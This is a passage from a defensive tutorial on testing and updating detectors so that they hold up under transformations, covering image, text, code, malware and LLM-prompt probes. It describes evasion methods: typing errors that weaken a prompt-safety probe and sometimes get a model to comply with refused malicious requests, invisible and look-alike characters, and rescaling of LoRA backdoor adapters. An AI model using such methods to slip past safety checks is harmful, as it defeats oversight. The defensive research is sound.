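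Pooling nearly eliminated the loss when the errors were close together, but it helped much less when they were spread out. The probe that averaged a small network's outputs over all tokens lost 16.8 points, more than twice as much as the basic probe. A plain average gives disturbed tokens as much weight as intact ones, and about half of the content tokens were disturbed. The attention probe can learn to give disturbed tokens less weight, and the probe that keeps the largest values can draw them from intact tokens. Both lost less than the basic probe, but about eight times as much as they did with errors near the end.

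The main comparison tested augmentation and the moved readout only on errors near the end of the message, so there are no figures for either on scattered errors, and the 0.6 points may not hold there. Errors in every second word are far more than normal typing produces, but an attacker can easily add them. They also sometimes led the language model to comply with a malicious request that it had refused when the spelling was correct, so the same errors can weaken both the probe and the model's own safeguards.

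A detector that loses less to an attack can still catch fewer of the altered prompts. David and colleagues also trained probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the basic probe's average TPR at 1% FPR fell 3.5 points, from 38.9% on clean prompts to 35.4% on prompts with typing errors near the end. The probe with the moved readout lost slightly more, 4.5 points, but its TPR was higher both before and after the change, at 47.2% and 42.7%. Unfamiliar data lowered both probes' TPR far more than the typing errors did.

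## Testing whether the defence holds

The defender can check built-in invariance without labels, but for augmentation she has to measure how many items the detector catches at many settings. One procedure works for both:

1. Score several versions of each item and compare the scores.
2. Set the threshold on untransformed good items, keep it there, and measure TPR over a grid of attack parameters and combinations.
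3. Transform the good items as well, and measure FPR at the same threshold.
4. Have someone who knows how the detector works try to evade it.

Step 1 should find only rounding errors if the detector has built-in invariance. For a detector trained with augmentation, it shows where the scores change most, which is where the grid needs to be finest.

### Comparing scores across an orbit

For an item x and transformations g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>n</sub>, the defender computes the largest change in score:

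$$\max_j \; |f(g_j(x)) - f(x)|$$

32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits. For scores between 0 and 1, a difference of around a millionth between an item's scores before and after the transformation is therefore normal, while a difference of a hundredth points to a fault. The tester should also check that unrelated items get different scores, because a detector that gives every item the same score would also pass this test.

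Built-in invariance has to hold for any weights, so a defender can test it before training. *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) tests equivariance this way, by measuring the error of networks with random weights. The defender can then catch a faulty design in minutes instead of after a training run.

Such faults can be very small. Many image networks shrink the picture by keeping the largest value in each block of pixels. Take a row of five pixels, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4, and blocks of two. The network keeps 9 and 3 and ignores the last pixel. In the mirrored row, 4, 3, 2, 1, 9, it keeps 4 and 2 and ignores the 9. With six pixels, nothing is left over and both rows give the same values in opposite order. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, prove that a network designed for quarter turns is exact only if every layer satisfies

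$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0$$

where i is the width of the layer's input, k the width of a block and s the step between blocks. They trained one small "rotation-invariant" network to tell a picture from its own quarter turn. It succeeded perfectly at 32 × 32 pixels and could not do it at 33 × 33.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this fault. On upright CIFAR-10 photographs, the network with the broken symmetry scored 94.8% and the exact one 93.4%. Averaged over all four quarter turns, the broken network fell to 79.2%, while the exact one stayed at 93.4%. Training can also make the fault worse. In a network trained on ImageNet, the error in the last stage was higher than with random weights, so the defender should repeat the test on the finished detector.

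The test also reveals faulty features. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a weight-based detector whose features include the size of the product BA and the spread of its singular values. An attacker cannot change these by rewriting the file in an equivalent form, but can use the rescaling described earlier to change another feature, the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of B and A. Norm statistics of BA separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly in the study's own collection, so the defender could probably drop the ratio with little loss of accuracy.

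She should run the comparison once on data in memory and again on files that someone has saved, cropped or converted. Storing 0.1 as a 16-bit number rounds it to about 0.09998. In the earlier rank-one adapter, this rounding changes the norm of the product from 11.180 to 11.178 after the attacker's rescaling. That is harmless for most files, but a file close to a tie can change to a different canonical form. She should therefore report the average change, the largest change and the share of verdicts that flip.

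Only quarter turns and mirror images map a square pixel grid exactly onto itself. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) reports a relative error of 0.134 for a rotation-equivariant layer at an angle of about 115 degrees. Discarding pixels without smoothing first raised the error to 0.217, while smoothing first reduced it to 0.153. Centred kernel alignment, a popular similarity measure, barely changed as the error rose, so comparing the outputs directly is safer. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) warns that tests using whole-pixel shifts miss errors that appear when an image is shifted by a fraction of a pixel.

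Rotating a picture also leaves empty corners, which a network can use to detect the rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues black out everything outside a central circle, in both training and testing, to measure the effect of rotation alone. An attacker's picture may still have its corners, so the defender also needs to test with the corners left in.

The comparison should cover the whole pipeline. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tested a text detector with and without normalisation in training and at scoring, and found that it performed worse under two kinds of attack when only one stage used normalisation.

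### Average and worst settings

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, show how much the test result depends on how the tester picks the attack parameter. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image, and measured the accuracy of models trained with and without random rotations and shifts.

| How the tester picks the setting | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, augmented |
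|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 92.6% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| One random setting | 60.9% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 85.9% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 20.1% | 79.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Worst of 775 settings on a grid | 2.8% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

With augmentation, about two in five CIFAR-10 images still fail at some setting in a grid search, although tests on random settings make the problem seem solved. Gradient search, the standard way to find small pixel changes that fool a network, did worse here than trying ten random settings. Sehwag and colleagues had a similar experience. The angles that fool a network lie in separate parts of the range, so testing only its two ends isn't enough.

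A grid is fine enough when refining it no longer changes the result. Yang and colleagues used the same 775 settings in their rotation experiments. When they tried 7,500 settings on part of their tests, accuracy was only slightly lower.

Combinations of transformations need their own tests. The augmented CIFAR-10 network kept 76.3% accuracy against the worst rotation and 79.0% against the worst shift, but only 58.9% against the worst combination of the two. The grid of tested transformations should also extend beyond the training range, up to the point where the transformed item becomes useless to the attacker.

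Worst-case accuracy can mean accuracy at the single most damaging setting, or accuracy when an attacker picks the most damaging setting for each image. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests image detectors at several JPEG qualities without changing their decision rules. Between quality 100 and quality 30, balanced accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.7% for the best earlier detector and from 92.8% to 90.4% for the study's own, CuRe. Each figure was measured with one setting applied to all images, but an attacker who can query the detector can choose a setting for each image. If each of ten settings fools a different tenth of the images, accuracy is 90% at every setting, yet this attacker can get every image past the detector. The defender should report both kinds of worst-case accuracy.

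*SlopeGuard* (2026) follows a common test protocol that applies each transformation to an image with a probability of 50% and averages over all images, including the untouched ones. This average can hide poor results on transformed images. For example, a detector that catches 90% of untouched images and 40% of compressed ones would score 65%. It is clearer to score the same images with and without the transformation, as Gushchin and colleagues do, and to give a confidence interval for the difference.

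### Why the good items need transforming too

Ordinary users also compress photographs, correct their grammar and paste text that contains invisible characters. A detector that treats these changes as a sign of machine origin will catch more attacked items, but it will also wrongly flag more human work. A test that transforms only machine-made items will show the increase in detections but not the increase in false positives.

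Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured both. They ran nine text detectors on the eleven attacks of the RAID text benchmark (99 detector–attack pairs), using 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written source texts. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each threshold at 1% FPR and measured everything on the other half. They calculated a one-sided AUROC, which compares attacked machine texts with unaltered human texts, and a two-sided AUROC, which compares attacked machine texts with human texts that went through the same attack.

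In the one-sided comparison, 22 pairs appeared to improve under attack, 18 of them significantly. In the two-sided comparison, no pair improved significantly and 39 became significantly worse. On a second collection, DetectRL, 17 of 63 pairs improved in the one-sided comparison. In the two-sided comparison, none improved significantly and 54 became significantly worse.

| Detector and attack | AUROC without attack | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | TPR without attack | TPR under attack | Attacked human texts flagged |
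|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, zero-width spaces | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 74% | 30% | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector, which scores a text by how probable its words are under a language model, flags nearly everything that contains zero-width spaces, so it looks almost perfect in the one-sided test. Deleting these characters first brought its false positive rate back from 98.5% to 1.0%. Zero-width spaces also raised the detection rate of Binoculars in the 2025 contest described earlier, and Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars flags 62% of human texts that contain them.

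Paraphrase raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors but lowered TPR for all nine. AUROC is based on comparing every machine text with every human text, so it can rise when machine texts scoring far below the threshold outrank more human texts. For example, if seven of ten machine texts outscore all human texts and three outscore none, AUROC is 0.70, and TPR at a threshold just above the human scores is 70%. If a paraphraser makes the machine texts' scores more alike, so that six outscore all human texts and four outscore 90% of them, AUROC rises to 0.96 but TPR at the same threshold falls to 60%.

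Two-sided AUROC can also mislead. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of human texts too, so the two-sided figure for Binoculars fell only to 0.80 while TPR dropped from 74% to 30%. An attacker can change his own texts without changing anyone else's, so the most useful pair of numbers is TPR on attacked bad items and FPR on transformed good items, both at the original threshold. For paraphrase, the FPR depends on how the defender labels human texts that a model has rewritten. Shill and Nandi count them as human, but some schools would not.

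For images, the direction scores move after a transformation helps explain a failure. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) subtracts each image's original score from its score after the transformation, then averages the differences separately for real and generated images. If scores for real images rise and scores for generated ones fall by a similar amount, the transformation has destroyed evidence. If both move in the same direction, the detector treats the transformation itself as evidence.

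They demonstrated this with three small detectors. After training with random compression of both classes, the average shifts were 0.08 for real images and −0.03 for generated ones. After training on compressed real and uncompressed generated images, the shifts were −0.49 and −0.57. With the compression reversed, the shifts were 0.62 and 0.25. The two biased detectors looked much the same when both classes were tested at equal quality, but differed when real and generated images had different qualities, so the defender should test those combinations too. One published detector, AIDE, gained accuracy and AUROC under compression on one dataset while its scores for both classes drifted towards "real".

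### Attackers who know the detector

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues for assuming that the attacker knows the detector, because the detector's code is often public or obtainable and because, by Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it is known. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that a detector that withstands a fixed attack may fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the search. High accuracy on existing attacks can't rule out such a failure. For example, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for three model families but leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

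An attacker who knows a normalisation rule looks for whatever it fails to map. Shill and Nandi wrote a table of 47 look-alikes to undo the RAID attack. The attack replaces a capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, but the table covered only the Greek one. They recovered only 31% of attacked texts exactly, although the cleaned texts looked almost identical to the originals. The full Unicode list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small table. However, detection recovered no better, and four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts. The defender can search for gaps by running every character that resembles a letter through the normaliser and listing those that come out unchanged.

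Against built-in invariance, an attacker uses changes outside the set the detector was built to handle. Invariance to quarter turns and mirror images doesn't cover a turn of 20 degrees, as the purpose-built network of Yang and colleagues showed. Protection against one set of changes can also weaken a detector against another. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on small pixel changes lowered accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 26.0% to 1.2% on handwritten digits, though it raised accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict exists for a simple task with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Rotations and shifts can hide the reliable feature among the others, and slight noise can overturn the weak ones, so a model that relies on either kind of feature is open to one of the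 two attacks.

A failed attack is little evidence that a defence holds if the attack was faulty. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists checks for this, including that attacks should succeed more often when larger changes are permitted, and always when changes are unlimited. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) gives six automatic measures for detecting failures in gradient-based attacks. In the table from Engstrom and colleagues, the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy under gradient search was 66.1%, slightly higher than with no attack, which is a clear sign that the search failed.

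These checks need adapting to the defence. If a detector is monotonic and its features can only rise, even unlimited additions should never get a flagged file past it. The defender can instead run the same attack on a version of the detector without the defence, as Herzog and colleagues did with their Android malware detector.

An attacker without access to the detector can attack similar ones and hope that the result transfers. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), an image-detector benchmark unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name, provides 216,000 images altered to attack seven detectors together. Before building it, the researchers measured how well attacks transferred between detectors, including three based on CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions) and two similar convolutional networks. The table gives the relative fall in AUROC when no pixel changes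 by more than 16/255.

| Changes computed against | Fall for the other CLIP-based detectors | Fall for the two convolutional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP-based detector | 78–95% | 4–6% |
| One of the two convolutional detectors | 2–41% | 93–99% (for the other one) |
| Six detectors, without the one under test | 87–98% | 74–87% |

An attack on one detector mostly transferred within its own family, but an attack on six transferred to every detector left out. A defender who tests only with a surrogate from another family will therefore overestimate her detector's robustness. Random noise within the same limits lowered AUROC by 10–16%, so the damage came from the search for misleading changes rather than from lower image quality. Five independently trained detectors lost 20–81% on the finished benchmark.

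The figures overstate what an evader alone would achieve, because Eddoubi and colleagues also altered real images, pushing each class towards the other. The changes are also measurably large at this limit. Eddoubi and colleagues say that a detector that fails the benchmark is not robust, but one that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

### Random preprocessing

An older idea was to transform each input at random before scoring, so that the attacker couldn't prepare for the exact version the model would see. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) showed that this had disappointed because many such defences weren't random enough. Against a defence that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way, an ordinary 50-step attack still succeeded on every image.

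Defences with more randomness did resist attack, but only because the model was not invariant to the random transformation. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses the sign of a single feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each class. The defence adds noise with an average of 1. Their formulas give the following results when the noise has a variance of 1 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5.

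| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Noise appears to help in the middle column because that column leaves out items the classifier already got wrong. The last column shows that fewer items survive with noise. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy but remove the apparent robustness. The same happened on photographs with up to six random transformations. Retraining raised accuracy above 90%, and attacks then succeeded almost every time.

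Those attacks made small pixel changes rather than using the transformations that the defence applied, so the result isn't evidence against augmentation as a defence against a listed transformation. It does mean that a defender who trains a model to be invariant to her own random preprocessing should expect the randomness to add little protection.

### Signs of failure and their repair

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
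|---|---|---|
| Scores differ across an orbit even with random weights | A layer or feature breaks the symmetry | Change the input size or replace the feature, then test again before training |
| Scores agree in memory but not after saving or cropping | Rounding, resampling or a near-tie in the canonical form | Train on converted files and smooth images before shrinking them |
| High average TPR, low worst-case TPR | Training missed the settings that fool the detector | Add a penalty for differing scores or train on the worst samples |
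| TPR drops just beyond the training range | The range was too narrow | Widen it, or build in the invariance if an exact description exists |
| Single transformations work, combinations fail | Training applied one at a time | Train on chains of transformations |
| AUROC rises under attack, TPR falls | Scores bunch together below the threshold | Judge by TPR at the fixed threshold |
| The detector flags many transformed good items | It treats the transformation as a sign of a bad item | Normalise, or transform good items in training |
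| Scores of both classes move the same way | The classes had different processing in the training data | Process both classes alike and retrain |
| Normalised text still evades detection | Characters missing from the table, or different cleaning in training and use | Extend the table to match the attack and use the same cleaning in both |
| The attack fails even with the defence switched off | The attack is faulty | Search a grid, or try more settings |

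## Updating the defence when a new transformation appears

Every defence described so far starts from a list of known transformations, and attackers will eventually use one that isn't on it. The damage depends on how well the existing defence works against the new transformation and how quickly the defender can extend it.

### Whether augmentation carries over

Vulnerability detectors predict from a function's source code whether it contains a security flaw. Someone who wants to hide a flaw can rewrite the function without removing it. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested whether training a detector on one kind of rewriting protects it against another.

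They fine-tuned six language models for code on two collections. CodeXGLUE has 26,400 C functions, 45.6% of them vulnerable, and VulDeePecker has 61,600 samples, 28.7% of them vulnerable. They then wrote ten changes that preserve what a function does:

- renaming the function or its parameters, or reordering the parameters
- inserting white space, a comment, a comment made of code from the training set, or code that never runs
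- removing all comments
- moving the function's body into a separate function, or calling an extra function that has no effect.

An eleventh change applies one of the ten at random to each function. The table gives the average score on unaltered code and the average loss when the test code is altered.

| Change in training | Change in testing | CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
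| None | None | 65.7% | 87.2% |
| None | One of the eleven | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| The same as in testing | One of the eleven | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| A different one | One of the eleven | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the same transformation recovered 69.0% of the loss on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, averaged over the six models. Training on a different transformation increased the loss by an average of 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the transformations they trained on.

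The 77.5% overstates the harm because it is an average of percentages, raised by CoTexT, whose loss more than tripled from a very small starting point (0.6 to 2.0 points). After training on a different transformation, two of the six models lost slightly less on VulDeePecker, but all six lost more on CodeXGLUE.

Training on a mixture of changes carried over better. When Risse and Böhme trained models on a random mixture that left out the tested change, the models recovered some of their lost performance, but less than when trained on the tested change itself. Risse and Böhme expected this because some of the changes are similar. For example, three of the ten add or remove comments.

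These were also weak detectors. Labelling every CodeXGLUE function harmless would give about 54% accuracy. When the researchers checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they could confirm a flaw in only 68. They also tested the models on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, where guessing gives 50%. Models with ordinary training averaged 43.4%, so they were evidently relying on features that have little to do with the flaw. A detector that uses better evidence may be less affected by an unfamiliar transformation.

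Later results mostly support the view that robustness depends on the particular change. UniXcoder had the largest loss of the six models on CodeXGLUE, 4.3 points. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), it lost only 0.1% on average under four other changes, such as negating a condition and swapping its branches, while most models did worse. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of augmentation by restructuring code and describes the gains as limited and inconsistent. Selecting which code the detector receives does not remove the problem either. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses a graph of the program's structure to make this selection, but on one dataset the changes still lowered precision and raised recall.

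Direct replications are scarce. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) applies seven similar changes to newer and larger models, but only in testing, so it can't show whether augmentation carries over. Outside code, *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for quantum image classifiers. Adversarial training on attacks computed against one simple model helped much less against attacks computed against convolutional networks. Changing the architecture helped more against those attacks.

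### What built-in invariance leaves to do

Risse and Böhme note that preprocessing could handle some of their transformations. A normalisation step that deletes comments, standardises white space and gives the function and its parameters fixed names would cover six of the ten. It would work for any comment or name, including those the defender has never seen. But it would not handle reordered parameters, which lowered the models' accuracy by between 2.3 and 10.6 points.

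Built-in invariance therefore handles unknown parameters of a known transformation, but not unknown transformations. For each new transformation, the defender needs a new canonical form, feature set or architecture. Monotonic detectors need the same kind of change if the new transformation lowers a feature. ERDALT learns its merged features from attack examples, so it needs examples of the new attack.

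The amount of work depends on which part of the defence has to change. If a new look-alike letter appears, the maintainer adds a line to the normaliser's table. The detector's weights can stay as they are, provided that the normaliser leaves ordinary texts unchanged. If the architecture has to be replaced, the maintainer must train a new detector from scratch.

A new normalisation step can also break an old one. Suppose a defender already sorts a network's neurons by the length of their incoming weights, and attackers start rescaling neurons. She adds the division by length described earlier, but puts it after the sorting. Sorting keeps two neurons with lengths 3 and 5 in that order. If an attacker multiplies the first neuron's weights by 10, the lengths become 30 and 5, and sorting swaps the neurons. The division then removes the factor of 10 but leaves the neurons swapped, so the detector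 receives a different input. To avoid this, she has to divide first. Every length is then 1, so she has to sort by something that still differs between neurons, such as their first weight.

| | Data augmentation | Built-in invariance |
|---|---|---|
| What she must know | How to produce realistic examples | Exactly what the transformation changes |
| What she must build | A generator of transformed samples | A canonical form, feature set or architecture |
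| What she must retrain | The detector's weights | Nothing, if ordinary items reach the detector unchanged; otherwise the weights |
| What she must re-test | TPR for new and old transformations, alone and combined, and FPR | Equal scores for new and old transformations, the order of the steps, TPR and FPR |
| How long attackers have | Until she has samples and has retrained | Until she has an exact description; after that, minutes for a table entry or a full development cycle for an architecture |

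Re-testing grows with the list under augmentation. A sixth transformation raises the number of combinations calculated earlier from about 161,000 to about 1.77 million.

### When one defence weakens another

Retraining against a new transformation changes weights that also protect against the old ones. In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) found an early example in image models. They trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on randomly rotated images, widening the range of angles step by step. The networks' predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under small pixel changes chosen to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on all angles changed more than half of its predictions when the attacker could alter each pixel by up to 2/255.

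Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel changes made predictions less stable under rotation. Training for one and then the other did not help, because networks that first learned to tolerate shifted images lost that tolerance during adversarial training.

Kamath and colleagues also offer a theorem, but the case they emphasise is impossible. That case assumes a classifier that is almost always right under an attack strong enough to swap the features of the two classes. Such a classifier would be almost always wrong on unaltered items, which contradicts the assumption because the theorem counts leaving an item unaltered as an attack. Their experiments on four image collections are better evidence.

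In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks. Accuracy under two standard pixel attacks rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. This result is compatible with the earlier study if the harm there came from training on a wide range of rotations rather than from the equivariant structure, but neither study tests this directly. Wang, Uddin and colleagues prove that sensitivity to pixel changes is the same for every rotated version of an image, but not that it is lower than in an ordinary network, so their theory doesn't settle the question.

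In the earlier tests by Engstrom and colleagues, even the direction of the effect differed between two image collections. A defender can't predict from the literature which of her defences will interfere, so she has to repeat the old tests after every update. Normalisation has the advantage that a step placed in front of an unchanged detector can't erase anything the detector has learned, though it can disrupt the other steps.

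### Continual robust training

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a defender who learns of attacks one after another. She deploys a model trained against the first attack. Each time she learns of a new attack, she has a grace period Δt to respond. During that period, the model's loss may rise as high as δ<sub>unknown</sub>. Afterwards, it must stay within a stricter limit, δ<sub>known</sub>, measured with the worst known attack for each item.

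Their defender starts with a long round of adversarial training and then fine-tunes the model briefly for each new attack. In both stages they add a penalty to the loss:

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of raw scores the model gives to the possible classes, and C(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of versions of x<sub>i</sub> that the attack can produce. This resembles the earlier penalty for differing scores, but uses only the version whose scores move furthest.

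The reasoning behind the penalty starts with two attacked versions of one item, x′ from the first attack and x″ from the second. Suppose that moving the scores by a distance s changes the loss ℓ by at most M<sub>1</sub>s. Going from one version's scores to the other's by way of the original can't be shorter than going directly, so

$$\ell(h(x'), y) - \ell(h(x''), y) \;\le\; M_1\big(\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert_2 + \lVert h(x'') - h(x)\rVert_2\big)$$

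Let d<sub>1</sub>(x) and d<sub>2</sub>(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the scores of x, and let M<sub>2</sub> be the largest possible loss. For n randomly drawn items, the average losses L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> under the two attacks then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

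The last term allows for sampling error. With 10,000 items, ρ = 0.05 and M<sub>2</sub> = 1, it is about 0.014.

The penalty reduces d<sub>1</sub> for an attack the defender can train on, but it does not directly reduce d<sub>2</sub> for an attack she has not seen, so the bound does not guarantee protection against new attacks. The bound also requires a loss with an upper limit, which the usual training loss does not have.

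In practice, some protection did carry over. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel changes of limited total size, with and without the penalty. When an attacker slightly warped the images, an attack absent from training, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4% and roughly doubled training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. This is a better result than any in the vulnerability study. But in a test of twelve attacks, a weaker penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all of them from 0.1% to only 5.9%.

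They then introduced three attacks in turn: warping, limited changes to each pixel, and colour shifts. The table shows accuracy after the last update for several ways of choosing which attacks to use in fine-tuning.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | Total-size limit | Warping | Per-pixel limit | Colour shifts | Worst of the four | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
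| Newest only, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Old and new, harder ones more often | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Old and new, harder ones more often, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Protection against warping was 54.5% just after the update for warping, but later fine-tuning on only the newest attack nearly erased it. The penalty preserved some of this protection, but continuing to train on old attacks preserved more. A defender should therefore keep the generators and samples for every transformation the defence has covered.

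Retraining from scratch on the worst of all four attacks took 61.1 hours and gave 37.4% in the worst-of-four column. All the penalised training and updates together took 26.9 hours. The last update took only 3.4 hours, and that speed matters most while an attack is under way. But retraining from scratch protected better on the two other image collections. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general. A sensible compromise is to fine-tune at once and retrain fully later.

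Detectors of generated images show the same pattern when new generators appear. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) ordered image generators by release date and updated their detector whenever its accuracy on a new one fell below 90%. Each of the 13 updates used between 100 and 1,000 training images. Fine-tuning on only the newest generator gave a final average accuracy of 73.9% across all generators, while retraining on all the accumulated data gave 96.0% and replaying a tenth of the old data gave 90.7%. Their own method reached 92.2% by keeping 500 old images, penalising weight changes that would harm performance on earlier generators, and averaging the old and new weights after each update.

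The 90% trigger is useful in practice but requires labelled images from the new generator. A defender who doesn't know that a transformation exists has no such labels, so the grace period effectively starts after the attack has begun.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a detector on the unlabelled items it receives in use. *DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a two-branch detector of generated images. One branch uses a pre-trained model that captures what a picture shows. The other shuffles small patches of the picture and looks for local statistical traces of generation. A gate gives the first branch a weight of m and the second 1 − m.

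For each batch of 64 images, the detector takes ten training steps before classifying them. These steps make the combined prediction more confident and penalise disagreement between the branches. The penalty is scaled by 4m(1 − m), where m is the gate's weight on one branch, so it is strongest when both branches are weighted equally. The factor is 1 at m = 0.5 and 0.36 at m = 0.9. Further terms keep the detector close to its original version, and only about 540,000 of its 98 million parameters can change.

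Tan and colleagues left one generator at a time out of training and tested the detector on it. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 92.0%, compared with 91.4% for the best competing detector, which doesn't adapt. Adaptation helped more when the test images were also blurred, resized, JPEG-compressed or changed in colour, raising average accuracy from 82.8% to 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for the competitor. Adaptation added 4.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 2.8 milliseconds.

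Adapting without labels can also make a detector worse. When Tan and colleagues applied three other adaptation methods to the same detector, average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.9%, 84.5% and 81.3%. A detector adapted this way can train on its own mistakes. If both branches give a generated image a score of 0.1, they agree, and training for confidence lowers the score further.

The test conditions were also favourable, because every batch came from a single unfamiliar source and nobody tried to manipulate the adaptation. Real traffic mixes many sources, and an attacker who can upload many images could try to steer the updates. The results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the FPR stays fixed as the scores shift. A defender who uses this method should keep a fixed set of labelled good items, score it regularly, and restore the original weights if too many of the items reach the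 threshold. The updates don't remove built-in invariance, but a monotonic detector keeps its guarantee only if every update satisfies the constraint on its weights.

### A sixth transformation for the malware detector

The malware detector described earlier covers reordered imports, renamed sections, equivalent functions, added content and packing. Suppose new malware loads system functions at run time instead of listing them as imports. Like packing, this lowers the import counts, so the monotonic detector's guarantee does not apply.

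The defender estimates that 200 such files arrive each day and that the detector catches 30% of them at its usual FPR. In 150 of the files, the names of the hidden functions still appear as readable text. In the other 50, the author has encoded them.

For built-in invariance, she can add the function names found in a program's text to its import counts. Moving a readable name from the import list to the text then leaves the total unchanged. She must merge equivalent functions after this step, so that the earlier defence also applies to names found in the text. Ordinary programs may get higher counts too, so she has to retrain the detector and reset its threshold. She expects this to take three days and to raise detection to 80% when the names are readable, but it does not help when they are encoded.

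She rarely has the source code of malware, so she augments her training data by lowering the import counts to simulate the change. A monotonic detector can't treat a low count as suspicious, so she also adds a feature that rises when a program loads functions in the usual way. As with packing, she applies the same changes to harmless programs. She expects to finish in one day and catch 60% of files with readable names and 50% of those with encoded names.

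| Choice | Missed per day once ready | Missed in 30 days | Missed per day if every attacker encodes the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 140 | 4,200 | 140 |
| Augmentation, ready after 1 day | 85 | 2,605 | 100 |
| Merged count, ready after 3 days | 65 | 2,175 | 140 |
| Augmentation first, then both | 55 | 1,795 | 100 |

The last row assumes that the two defences don't interfere. The figures are invented, but they show why the choice shouldn't depend on speed alone. Augmentation is ready sooner, but the merged count misses fewer files over the month. The merged count keeps this advantage only until attackers start encoding the names, which they have good reason to do once it blocks them.

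She therefore deploys the augmented detector after one day and adds the merged count two days later, keeping the augmented samples in training. Before each release, she checks that reordering imports, renaming sections and swapping equivalent functions still leave the score unchanged, and that added content never lowers it. She then measures TPR again on packed files, including those that also load their functions while running. If the second release catches fewer packed files than the first, she keeps the first in service while retraining with more packed samples.
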